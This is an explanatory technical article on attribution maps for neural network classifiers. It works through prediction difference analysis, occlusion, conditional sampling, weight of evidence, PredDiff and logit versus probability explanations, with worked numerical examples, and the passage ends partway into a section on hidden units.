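# Marginalisation and gradient methods for explaining neural network decisions

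## What does it mean to attribute a network's decision to parts of its input?

An attribution map scores each feature of an input (in a photograph, each pixel) by how much it counted for or against one prediction of a neural network. People usually view the scores as a heat map laid over the image. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for GoogLeNet's prediction of "cockatoo" on a photograph of the bird. GoogLeNet, introduced in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), is a 22-layer image classifier with 1,000 classes. On the map, the bird's face is red, which marks evidence for "cockatoo", and parts of its body are blue, which marks evidence against it.

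The body is blue even though it is as much a part of the cockatoo as the face is. The scores measure what moved this network's output, and part of the real object can move it away from the correct class. Zintgraf and colleagues think the network most likely treated the body as evidence for its second-ranked class, "white wolf", but the map alone cannot confirm this.

Two large families of methods produce maps like this one. They start from different questions, and stating those questions exactly requires some terms from probability and calculus.

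### From pixels to probabilities

A classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers. The network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, 150,528 numbers in all, and returns a probability for every class. It is therefore a function from one list of numbers to another. To explain one prediction, a method picks a class $c$ and considers only the output $p(c \mid x)$, the probability of class $c$ given the image $x$.

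The network first gives each class a raw score, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cockatoo", "white wolf" and "tennis ball" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the wolf's logit rises to 2, the probability of "cockatoo" falls to about 0.47, although its own logit has not changed. Part of a cockatoo could therefore count against "cockatoo" by raising the logit of another class.

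The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of everything else, $p/(1-p)$. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4, or four to one. Odds register changes that probabilities hide near the ends of the scale: a move from 0.98 to 0.99 is a single percentage point, but it roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99. (Statisticians use "logit" for the logarithm of the odds. In a network with many classes that is a different number from the raw score.)

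The gradient is the list of slopes of a function, one for each input. For $f(x, y) = 3x + y^2$ at $x = 1$, $y = 2$, it is $(3, 4)$, so raising $x$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03, and raising $y$ by 0.01 raises it by about 0.04. An image classifier has one such slope for every colour value of every pixel.

The last two terms to define are marginal and conditional distribution. If a pixel is dark in 50 of 100 photographs and light in the others, its marginal distribution, which ignores the rest of the image, is half dark and half light. If it is dark in 19 of the 20 photographs whose neighbouring pixels resemble those in the image being explained, its conditional distribution given those neighbours is 95% dark. In real photographs the two distributions can differ greatly, because a pixel's value depends heavily on the pixels around it.

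### Two questions about one prediction

Marginalisation methods estimate what the network would predict if part of the image were unknown. They replace the part with many plausible values, run the network on each version, and average the predictions. The part's score is the distance between the original prediction and that average. Prediction difference analysis (PDA), the method behind the cockatoo map, works this way, with the distance measured in odds. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) places PDA in a wider class of 26 methods that simulate removing features. Some replace the feature with a neutral value, some average over a distribution of values, and some train separate models that never receive the feature.

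The other family of methods leaves the image intact and starts from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as part of the image changes infinitesimally from its current pixel values.

The two answers can differ even for a function of one variable. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. ReLU, used in GoogLeNet and many other networks, returns its input when the input is positive and 0 otherwise. The function therefore rises linearly from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, and stays at 1 for larger $x$. Suppose $x$ takes the values 0, 0.5 and 2 equally often in the dataset, so the average output is 0.5.

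| Actual $x$ | Output | Slope at $x$ | Output minus output at $x = 0$ | Output minus average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.5 |

At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, yet setting $x$ to 0 reduces the output to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues count this as a failure of plain gradients. They require that a feature receive a non-zero score whenever changing it alone from a reference value to its actual value changes the prediction. This is a reasonable requirement when the question is what removing a feature would do. But zero is the correct answer to the question about small changes, because moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01 does not change the output.

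The gradient can also be zero when a ReLU's input is negative. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which concerns language models, gives the example of a unit whose summed input is −2. Its output and slope are both 0, but raising the sum above zero would activate it. A zero gradient describes the function at one point and does not show that the feature is unimportant elsewhere.

At $x = 0.5$ the disagreement is reversed. The slope is at its steepest, but averaging over the dataset leaves the prediction unchanged because 0.5 happens to produce a typical output. This disagreement would not arise on a straight line. For $f(x) = 3x$, the slope is always 3 and the removal score is always 3 times the distance of $x$ from its average, so either number can be calculated from the other if the values of $x$ are available. The two answers diverge where the function bends, as a deep network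 does in many places.

The last two columns of the table also differ, although both describe removal, because overwriting $x$ with a fixed 0 is a different operation from averaging over its usual values. The choice between them matters a good deal for images.

### Covering part of the image with grey

The simplest way to remove part of a picture is to cover it, which is called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square step by step across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. In a picture of a pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the most probable label became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature detector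 in the network's fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, so looking at that detector alone would have given the wrong idea of what the prediction depended on.

As a formula, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give for occlusion in general, the score of patch $i$ is

$$R_i = f(x) - f(x \odot (1 - m_i)).$$

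Here $m_i$ is a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the patch becomes zero and the rest of the image is unchanged. If the class probability is 0.9 for the full image and 0.3 with the patch covered, the patch scores 0.6. In practice, a zero pixel is often grey. Zeiler and Fergus, for instance, subtract the average training image from every input, so zero stands for an average colour.

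Painting part of an image grey does not remove it from the input, because grey is also a colour. A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete rectangle of pixels, and as Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, no pixels can be left out. The filters process a grey square like any other content, as a uniform surface with four straight edges. When Jain and colleagues masked parts of a photograph of a flatworm, a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional classifier, labelled the results as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle and a cliff dwelling, depending on which parts were missing. When they blacked out a random half of many images, the predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "carton".

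Covering parts of an image with grey reduces a network's accuracy somewhat less than covering them with black. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) removed small square patches in random order from images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A ResNet-50's accuracy, averaged over the removal process, was 0.18 with black patches, 0.24 with grey ones, and 0.58 with a technique that keeps the covered region out of the network's calculations. The same patches were removed in each case, so the gap between 0.24 and 0.58 presumably comes from the grey fill rather than from the lost content.

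The outline of a patch also carries information. Balasubramanian and Feizi covered whole objects with masks that matched their outlines exactly. Accuracy on sunglasses and obelisks fell less than it should have, because the silhouette remained and the mask was close to the object's real colour. Sunglasses are often black, and obelisks are often grey. To check that shape was responsible, they cut each mask into four pieces, moved the pieces to opposite corners, and compared the results. In other cases, the mask's colour added evidence for the wrong class. A prairie grouse under a black mask was often classified as a black grouse. An occlusion score can therefore be too low or too high, depending on what the patch resembles.

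It is less clear how much this damages a map like the pomeranian's. Scattered patches are probably the worst case, because together they look like a maze or a crossword, whereas Zeiler and Fergus used one square at a time and the top label stayed "pomeranian" at most positions. Still, each score combines the effect of hiding part of the image with the effect of adding a grey square, and the map does not separate the two. Another colour would not help much, since the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls any fixed colour a questionable stand-in for missing content. Zintgraf and colleagues present PDA as a more rigorous version of the grey-patch experiment that uses sampled pixel values instead of grey.

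### Faithful maps and plausible maps

A map is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network's output depends on. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how sensible the map looks to a person. It describes an imaginary text classifier whose explanations highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the first kind more convincing, so they would trust the classifier at the right moments and do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome when someone acts on the explanation itself, as a judge might when given a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

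In the cockatoo map, the red face is plausible and the blue body much less so, but plausibility doesn't show whether the map is faithful. If GoogLeNet really did use the body as evidence for a wolf, the blue region is the most useful part of the map. A method that coloured the entire bird red would then produce a more plausible but less faithful map. Scoring a map by how much of it falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlights the leaf. Such a score would count the highlighted leaf as an error, but an object's setting can contribute to a prediction, and the leaf may have done so here.

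Comparing each map with a correct one would be far easier, but normally no correct one is available. An expert could draw one only by understanding how the network decides, as Samek and colleagues note, and would then not need the map. Human labels cannot replace it, because they record what a network ought to look at, while an explanation has to work for mistaken predictions too. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advised researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks until someone had settled what the ground truth is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

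Part of the difficulty would remain even with perfect knowledge of the network. We know the whole curve in the table, yet $x = 2$ scores 0, 1 or 0.5 depending on the question. A score can be correct only after someone has chosen the question and, for removal, the replacement values. Jacovi and Goldberg add that any explanation simplifies the process it describes and will therefore misrepresent it on some inputs, so they want faithfulness judged by degree.

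When a map looks wrong, the cause may be the network, the attribution method or the side effects of altering the image. Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could distinguish these. The blue on the cockatoo's body might come from a real confusion with wolves, or from replacement pixels that produced pictures unlike anything in GoogLeNet's training data. A common test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring pixels and tracks the prediction, but it has the same problem as the grey square, since the prediction may fall merely because the altered image is unlike the training data.

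## How does prediction difference analysis measure what a feature contributed?

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced prediction difference analysis (PDA) in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances* (2008), before the deep image classifiers that people now apply it to. The method works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It compares the prediction from the whole input with the prediction without one feature. The first takes a single run, but the second is harder to obtain because the network needs a complete input.

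### Making a feature unknown

According to Zintgraf and colleagues, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed three ways around this. The first is to mark the feature's value as unknown, which a few classifiers allow but ordinary image networks do not. The second is to retrain the classifier without the feature. For the single pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph, this would mean training 50,176 new networks. Their predictions also might not explain the original network, since a retrained network can learn to rely on other pixels instead.

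The remaining option keeps the trained classifier and marginalises the feature, averaging the prediction over its possible values:

$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}) = \sum_{x_i} p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})\; p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}, x_i).$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is all of the input except feature $i$. Each term is the classifier's output with feature $i$ set to one possible value, weighted by the probability of that value given the rest of the input. The pixel in the earlier example is 95% likely to be dark given its neighbours. If a network gives "cockatoo" a probability of 0.9 when that pixel is dark and 0.3 when it is light, the average is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.87.

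The weights in this sum are the conditional distribution, which is very hard to model when there are many features. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko therefore treated each feature as independent of the others and replaced $p(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})$ with the marginal distribution $p(x_i)$, which can be estimated by counting values in the dataset. The pixel's marginal distribution is half dark and half light, so the average becomes 0.6. When the pixel is dark, this approximation gives a fall of 0.3 instead of 0.03.

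Zintgraf and colleagues call this a very crude approximation for images. An earlier version of their work, *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), gives the example of a red pixel in a clear blue sky. A red pixel is very improbable given the surrounding sky, but the marginal distribution assigns it the same probability there as anywhere else.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging over the conditional distribution is the only way to remove features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. A sum with marginal weights still describes a well-defined experiment on the network, but its result is no longer the probability of the class given the remaining pixels.

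### Comparing the two predictions

Once both probabilities are available, there are several ways to compare them. Seo, Oh and Oh (2018), in *Regional Multi-scale Approach for Visually Pleasing Explanations of Deep Neural Networks*, write PDA as a generic procedure with an interchangeable comparison function. The simplest choice is subtraction. The 2008 paper also offers the difference of the logarithms, known as the information difference, and the weight of evidence, which is the difference of the log-odds:

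$$\mathrm{WE}_i(c \mid x) = \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x)}{1 - p(c \mid x)} - \log_2 \frac{p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}{1 - p(c \mid x_{\setminus i})}.$$

With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and one bit corresponds to a doubling of the odds. If marginalising a feature lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the odds fall from 9 to 1.5. Knowing the feature multiplied the odds by 6, so its score is $\log_2 6$, or about +2.585 bits. If the probability instead rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the odds go from 9 to 19 and the score is about −1.08 bits. The negative sign means the feature was evidence against the class, since the network assigns the class a higher probability without it.

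| Feature known | Feature marginalised | Difference | Difference of logs (bits) | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.585 | 2.585 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.078 | −1.078 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 3.335 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 3.322 | 3.335 |

The three measures agree on the sign but can differ greatly in size. For the last two rows, plain subtraction gives equal and very small values. The weight of evidence gives equal and large values, because the odds change about tenfold in both rows. The difference of logarithms is large for the change near 0 but almost zero for the one near 1. The choice of measure therefore matters a good deal for image classifiers, whose top prediction is often close to 1.

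Log-odds have a practical drawback, which is that they are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and a computer may round a very confident prediction to one of these. Zintgraf and colleagues follow the 2008 method in applying a Laplace correction first:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{pN + 1}{N + K},$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $K$ the number of classes. The formula treats $p$ as a share of $N$ counted examples and adds one imaginary example to every class, so no class ends up with none or with all of them.

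This correction puts a ceiling and a floor on the log-odds. At $p = 1$ the corrected probability is $(N+1)/(N+K)$, which leaves $(K-1)/(N+K)$ for all the other classes, so the odds are $(N+1)/(K-1)$. The ImageNet training set for 1,000 classes has 1,281,167 photographs, so the odds cannot exceed 1,281,168/999, or about 1,282, which is about +10.3 bits in log-odds. This ceiling is close to the logarithm of the number of training images per class and does not depend on how certain the network is. At $p = 0$ the odds are $1/(N+K-1)$, which gives a floor of about −20.3 bits.

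The correction can greatly reduce the score when a prediction is confident. A fall in probability from 0.99999 to 0.999 scores 6.6 bits without the correction and about 1.2 bits with it. Some correction is necessary, but this one shrinks the differences near certainty that log-odds would otherwise emphasise.

### The algorithm for images

Zintgraf and colleagues changed two things to make PDA usable on photographs. They removed square patches instead of single pixels, because they expected a network to be robust to the loss of one pixel, and they drew the replacement values from an approximate conditional distribution. They write in the 2016 version that one would ideally marginalise every possible subset of features, which is infeasible for tens of thousands of pixels. Their procedure for class $c$ is as follows.

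1. Run the network on the intact image and record the probability of $c$.
2. Choose a patch of $k$ by $k$ pixels, including all three colour values, and a larger patch of $l$ by $l$ pixels around it, centred as nearly as the edge of the image allows.
3. Draw new values for the inner patch from a model of how such patches look, given the pixels in the frame between the two squares. Run the network on the altered image. Do this $S$ times.
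4. Average the $S$ probabilities.
5. Compute the weight of evidence from this average and the original probability, and add it to a running total for every pixel in the inner patch.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every possible position of the patch.
7. Divide each pixel's total by the number of patches that contained it.

The usual settings were $k = 10$, $l = 14$ and $S = 10$. The inner patch then holds 300 colour values, and the two-pixel-wide frame around it holds 288. A pixel in the interior of the image belongs to 100 patches, so its score is an average of 100 weights of evidence, while a corner pixel belongs to only one patch.

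The model in step 3 is a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve over all 588 values at once. It consists of an average for each value and a covariance for each pair, and Zintgraf and colleagues estimated these from about 25,000 patches of ImageNet photographs. (Seo and colleagues describe the fit differently, with a mean and variance taken from the frame's own pixels, but the 2016 version is the inventors' own account.) If $a$ denotes the inner patch and $b$ the frame, the replacement values come from a Gaussian with

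$$\text{mean } \mu_a + \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(x_b - \mu_b), \qquad \text{covariance } \Sigma_{aa} - \Sigma_{ab}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}\Sigma_{ba}.$$

For example, suppose two pixels each have an average brightness of 120 and a standard deviation of 50, and their correlation is 0.9. If one has the value 200, the model gives the other a mean of 120 + 0.9 × 80 = 192 and a standard deviation of about 22 instead of 50, so its replacement is likely to be bright too.

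The covariance formula does not contain $x_b$, so the replacement values vary as much in a smooth sky as in dense foliage, although the sky is far more predictable. Zintgraf and colleagues called the Gaussian simple and expected better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further.

Zintgraf and colleagues use the same Gaussian for the entire image because they assume that a pixel's relation to its neighbours does not depend on where it is. This assumption is reasonable for photographs but less so for brain scans, which are aligned to a standard position. When they applied PDA to a classifier of MRI scans from HIV patients and healthy people, they also tried dividing the volume into a 20 by 20 by 20 grid and conditioning on the grid cell, and found the maps slightly easier to interpret.

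In steps 4 and 5, the algorithm averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose the original probability is 0.9, nine of the ten altered images also give 0.9, and the tenth gives 0.001. The mean is about 0.81 and the score is 1.08 bits. If the tenth image gives one in a million instead, the score is still 1.08 bits. Averaging the log-odds would have produced 1.31 bits in the first case and 2.31 in the second, so a single extreme sample could have roughly doubled the score. The marginalisation sum also requires averaging first, because it is a sum of probabilities.

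The calculation also works for units inside the network. A hidden unit's activation is not a probability, so it has no odds. Zintgraf and colleagues instead subtract the average activation from the original one and call the result the activation difference. For a feature map (the copies of one filter across the image), they average the scores over all its units. In a middle layer of GoogLeNet, they found one feature map that responded mostly to animals' eyes and another that responded mostly to the background.

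### What patch size and sampling do to the map

Zintgraf and colleagues tested the effect of patch size by varying $k$ on a photograph of an elephant, keeping $l$ four pixels larger. They used AlexNet, an older and simpler classifier than GoogLeNet. To their surprise, removing even a single pixel measurably changed the prediction. With such small patches, the map traced the object's outline clearly, but the signs were hard to interpret. Larger patches gave smoother maps in which the regions for and against a class were easier to read, but very large patches made the map blurry. The researchers settled on $k = 10$ for ImageNet photographs.

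Conditional sampling probably helps produce the outlines. Inside a patch of grey skin, the surrounding pixels nearly determine the missing one, so the replacement hardly differs from the original. At the edge of the elephant, the surrounding pixels are a much poorer guide to the missing one. The blur comes from step 7. If only one pixel mattered to the network, every patch containing it would receive a high score, and that score would count towards every pixel in the patch. With $k = 10$, the single pixel would appear on the map as a soft blob 19 pixels wide.

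Zintgraf and colleagues stress that the maps for large patches are not just averages of the maps for small ones. Removing a hundred pixels together also removes the information they carry jointly, whereas removing them one at a time always leaves the other ninety-nine in place. The patch size $k$ therefore affects what a map measures, so two maps of the same prediction with different $k$ can both be correct.

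Seo and colleagues replaced the square patches with superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that follow the visible contours. They divided the image at five scales, from 2 to 32 regions, and averaged the five maps. In a photograph with two dogs, filling the region of the Samoyed with background-like colours reduced the network's score for "Samoyed" from 70.63% to 0.01%, which would be a weight of evidence of about 14.5 bits. The maps depended heavily on the scale. Coarse regions captured the shape of a large violin, but the smaller Samoyed appeared properly only with 8 regions or more. Their version also sets all negative scores to zero, so it cannot show evidence against a class, as PDA otherwise can.

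Zintgraf and colleagues compared marginal with conditional sampling using GoogLeNet and photographs of an ostrich and a saxophone. In the marginal version, they replaced each patch with patches from the same location in other photographs. The conditional maps concentrated more closely on the object. The marginal maps also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours, most visibly in the saxophone picture. They reported the same tendency throughout their experiments and used only conditional sampling from then on.

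This is weak evidence that the conditional maps are more faithful. The maps were judged by eye, and a map that closely follows the object looks more plausible whether or not the network used only that region. The better argument for conditional sampling is that, mathematically, it comes closer to the sum PDA is meant to compute.

Conditional sampling also changes what a low score means. Zintgraf and colleagues write that a feature now gets a high score only if it matters for the class and is hard to predict from the pixels around it. In the example of the dark pixel, the network's response was the same under both kinds of sampling, yet the score was 2.6 bits with marginal weights and 0.4 with conditional ones. A pale area on a conditional PDA map can therefore mean either that the network did not use those pixels or that it used them heavily but they were easy to predict from their neighbours,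 so the map alone does not show whether the network used the region.

### The 2022 reformulation

*PredDiff* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2021; final version 2022) generalises the method. It allows any group of features and any imputer, the paper's term for the rule or model that supplies the replacement values. It also treats regression, where a model predicts a quantity, separately from classification.

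For regression, the score is the model's prediction minus its expected prediction when the feature is unknown. In a linear model this reduces to $\beta_j\,(x_j - E[x_j \mid \text{rest}])$, where $\beta_j$ is the feature's coefficient. If the coefficient is 3, a patient's measurement is 10 and its expected value given the other measurements is 8, the score is $3 \times (10 - 8) = 6$. A measurement equal to its expected value scores zero, however large its coefficient. Blücher and colleagues applied this formula to a model of mortality risk trained on health records of 14,407 people with 79 features each. The mean absolute score over the test set was largest for age, followed by systolic blood pressure.

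For classification they subtract logarithms of probabilities, not log-odds:

$$\bar m = \log_2 p(c \mid x) - \log_2 p(c \mid x_{\setminus i}).$$

Their reason concerns features that do not interact, which they define as features that are independent of each other within every class. Among pictures of cockatoos, for instance, a visible crest would make a visible beak neither more nor less likely. If $y$ and $z$ are two such features and the input contains nothing else, Bayes' rule gives

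$$p(c \mid y, z) = \frac{p(c \mid y)\; p(c \mid z)}{p(c)} \cdot \frac{p(y)\,p(z)}{p(y, z)}.$$

The two pieces of evidence multiply, and a logarithm turns the product into a sum. A score for $y$ based on logarithms therefore does not depend on $p(c \mid z)$, which is the desired result when the features do not interact. With raw probabilities, the score of the crest would rise and fall with the strength of the evidence from the beak. The last factor does not involve the class and reflects only how often the two features occur together. Blücher and colleagues eliminate it from their interaction scores by drawing the replacements for the two features independently. They report that only the logarithmic difference passes this test, while raw probabilities and log-odds fail.

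The objection to log-odds is less convincing when there are only two classes. Suppose "cockatoo" has a prior probability of 0.1, and each of two clues appears in 80% of cockatoo pictures and 20% of all others, independently within both groups. The odds are 1/9 with neither clue known, 4/9 with one and 16/9 with both. Each clue adds 2 bits of log-odds whether or not the other is known. In log-probability, a clue adds 1.62 bits if the other is unknown and 1.06 bits if it is known. The weight of evidence is therefore additive here, while the logarithmic difference is additive only after one removes the remainder.

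With 1,000 classes the log-odds lose this advantage, because "everything except cockatoo" is then a mixture of 999 classes, and clues that are independent within each class are generally not independent across the mixture. So the argument is strongest for the many-class image networks where PDA is popular. A drawback there is that the logarithmic difference is close to zero when a probability falls from 0.999 to 0.99.

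This makes it more important that the classifier is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 80% of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Blücher and colleagues calibrate theirs with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the earlier probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The ranking of the classes stays the same, but an overconfident network's probabilities become less extreme, which moves its predictions away from the flat end of the logarithm. Blücher and colleagues consider this the natural way to handle predictions that hardly change when a feature is removed. However, the map then explains the rescaled network, whose scores can differ in size from those of the original.

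They tested the classification formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, dividing each image into about 50 superpixels and using a neural network as the imputer. For the digits 4 and 5, the maps highlighted characteristic areas of blank space. Occlusion with the background colour cannot do this, because painting over a blank area changes nothing and gives a score of exactly 0. Averaging over plausible contents includes versions with ink in the blank area, and ink in the gap at the top of a 4 could make it look like a 9.

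Blücher and colleagues also attach error bars to the scores, because an average of a few random samples is imprecise. If the predictions on altered images average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the mean of ten of them has a standard error of about 0.06. For an original prediction of 0.9, one standard error either side of that mean gives a weight of evidence between 2.2 and 3.0 bits. Zintgraf and colleagues used 20 samples in 2016 and saw no significant difference beyond 10, perhaps because each pixel's score already averages over many overlapping patches. Blücher and colleagues, whose superpixels do not overlap, drew 600 samples for the digits.

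The error bars come from bootstrapping. Given 200 predictions on altered images, one draws 200 of them at random with replacement, computes the score, and repeats this many times. The range of the middle 95% of the results, for example, is a confidence interval, and computing it requires no further runs of the network. If the interval for a region includes zero, it is unclear whether the region counted for or against the class. The interval covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples, so an imputer that produces unrealistic replacements can give a very narrow interval around a misleading score.

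### PDA among other removal methods

Covert and colleagues describe every removal method by three choices: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it examines, and how it summarises the results into one score per feature. The table lists these choices for PDA and five other methods. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features (its Shapley value). LIME fits a simple additive model to the predictions on many partly masked inputs. RISE covers random parts of an image and scores each pixel by the average prediction for the versions in which it stayed visible. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and measures how much the model's error grows.

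| Method | Removal | Behaviour examined | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Overwrite with zeros | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| PDA | Average over the conditional distribution | One prediction | Remove each feature alone |
| SHAP | Average over the conditional or marginal distribution | One prediction | Shapley value |
| LIME (images) | Overwrite with default values | One prediction | Fit an additive model |
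| RISE | Overwrite with zeros | One prediction | Average prediction with the feature visible |
| Permutation test | Average over the marginal distribution | Error over the dataset | Remove each feature alone |

PDA differs from occlusion only in how it removes features. Occlusion places all the probability in the marginalisation sum on grey, so Blücher and colleagues regard it as a single-sample approximation of PDA. PDA differs from the conditional form of SHAP only in how it summarises the effects of removing features. PDA always leaves the rest of the input intact, which takes less computation and keeps the altered images closer to real ones, but can hide evidence that several features share.

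The classification does not capture every difference among the versions of PDA. Covert and colleagues list the method under conditional averaging, although the 2008 shortcut used the marginal distribution. Their table also omits the choice between log-odds, log-probabilities and activations, which can change a score from 3.3 bits to 0.01. Because the choices in the classification are independent, Covert and colleagues could recombine them to build and compare more than 60 new methods.

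Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, find that attribution still has no widely accepted theoretical foundation. They build one by defining scores for the simplest possible functions and adding these scores up. Their framework makes it easy to say how two methods differ, but it doesn't settle which is right. For a model with two inputs, one natural definition leads to a score that keeps the feature being scored and averages over the other. PDA does the reverse, so it measures what the prediction loses without a feature, while their score measures what the model predicts from that feature alone.

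## How does it show evidence for and against a particular class?

A PDA map explains whichever output of the network the user chooses. For a photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, one map can show the evidence for "pomeranian" and another the evidence for "tennis ball". The patch that contains the ball might score +2 bits in the "tennis ball" map and −1 bit in the "pomeranian" map. The second map needs no more runs of the network, because each run on an altered image returns a probability for every class.

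Positive scores mark evidence for the chosen class and negative scores mark evidence against it, both relative to the replacement patches. A patch therefore scores below zero if its content supports the chosen class less than the replacements do on average, even if it doesn't resemble any other class.

With only two classes, one map is enough, because the odds of one class are the inverse of the odds of the other, so swapping red and blue gives the other map. With 1,000 classes, a blue region shows that the patch is evidence for the other 999 as a group, but not which of them. Zintgraf and colleagues look to the second-ranked class for a likely candidate. When VGG, a 16-layer image classifier, recognised a balloon, the basket scored far higher than the rest of the picture, and the second-ranked class was "parachute". They presume that the network had learned to tell the two apart by the square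 basket. In the 2016 version of the paper, GoogLeNet's map for "tabby cat" has an intensely red ear and large blue areas on the face, and they suggest that the face looked more like another kind of cat. A second map, for the suspected class, would test such a guess. For example, if the cockatoo's body was evidence for "white wolf", it should be red in the wolf map.

### Logits and probabilities

The user also chooses whether to explain a class's logit or its probability. Because of the softmax, removing a patch can lower a class's probability either by lowering its logit or by raising another class's, but a logit map shows only the first effect.

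Zintgraf and colleagues compared logit maps with probability maps on AlexNet. For a photograph of an elephant, the three highest-ranked classes were all elephant subspecies. Their logit maps looked alike, since similar features identify any elephant. Their probability maps looked rather different and showed that the ears distinguished the three classes.

For example, suppose three kinds of elephant, A, B and C, have logits of 3, 1 and 0. Suppose also that removing the ears raises B's logit to 3 without changing the other two.

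| Class | Logit with ears | Logit without | Logit score | Probability with ears | Probability without | Weight of evidence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.49 | +2.50 |
| B | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.11 | 0.49 | −2.89 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | +0.82 |

Removing the ears lowers A's probability from 0.84 to 0.49, but the logit map for A is blank there because the ears don't affect A's logit. They raise A's probability only by lowering B's logit. They raise C's probability in the same way, so they get a positive probability score for C even though they don't affect its logit.

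The log-odds of a class $c$ with logit $z_c$ are

$$\ln\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \ln\sum_{j\neq c} e^{z_j}.$$

For a single altered image, the logit map shows the change in the first term, while the weight of evidence is the change in the whole expression, divided by $\ln 2$ to convert it to bits.

Ignoring the second term can distort a map, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) presents a classifier altered so that all its logits depend strongly on one corner of a late layer, while its probabilities stay the same. Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, gave unchanged maps for the probabilities and badly distorted ones for the logits. A removal map computed from the logits would have the same problem, since removing the region that controls their common level would change every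 logit and mark that region for every class. This network was altered on purpose, but *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that different training runs may also produce networks that behave alike near an image but have very different logits.

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) avoids the problem by explaining the difference between two logits, so each map shows why the network favours one class over another chosen class. Its maps are built from the network's internal activations, but the idea also works for removal. In the elephant example, the ears score +2 for A against B and 0 for A against C, which describes their role better than either of the other measures. Someone who can see only the probabilities can still compute this contrast for each altered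 image, because $z_A - z_B = \ln p_A - \ln p_B$.

The choice between explaining logits and explaining probabilities may matter less in some networks than in others. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that the difference shrinks as the number of classes grows. But AlexNet has 1,000 classes, and its elephant maps still differed clearly. The difference probably depends on how many classes have similarly high scores for the particular image.

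### Units inside the network

For a hidden unit, the map shows the activation difference, whose general form is

$$\mathrm{AD}_i(z \mid h) = g(z \mid h) - g(z \mid h_{\setminus i}),$$

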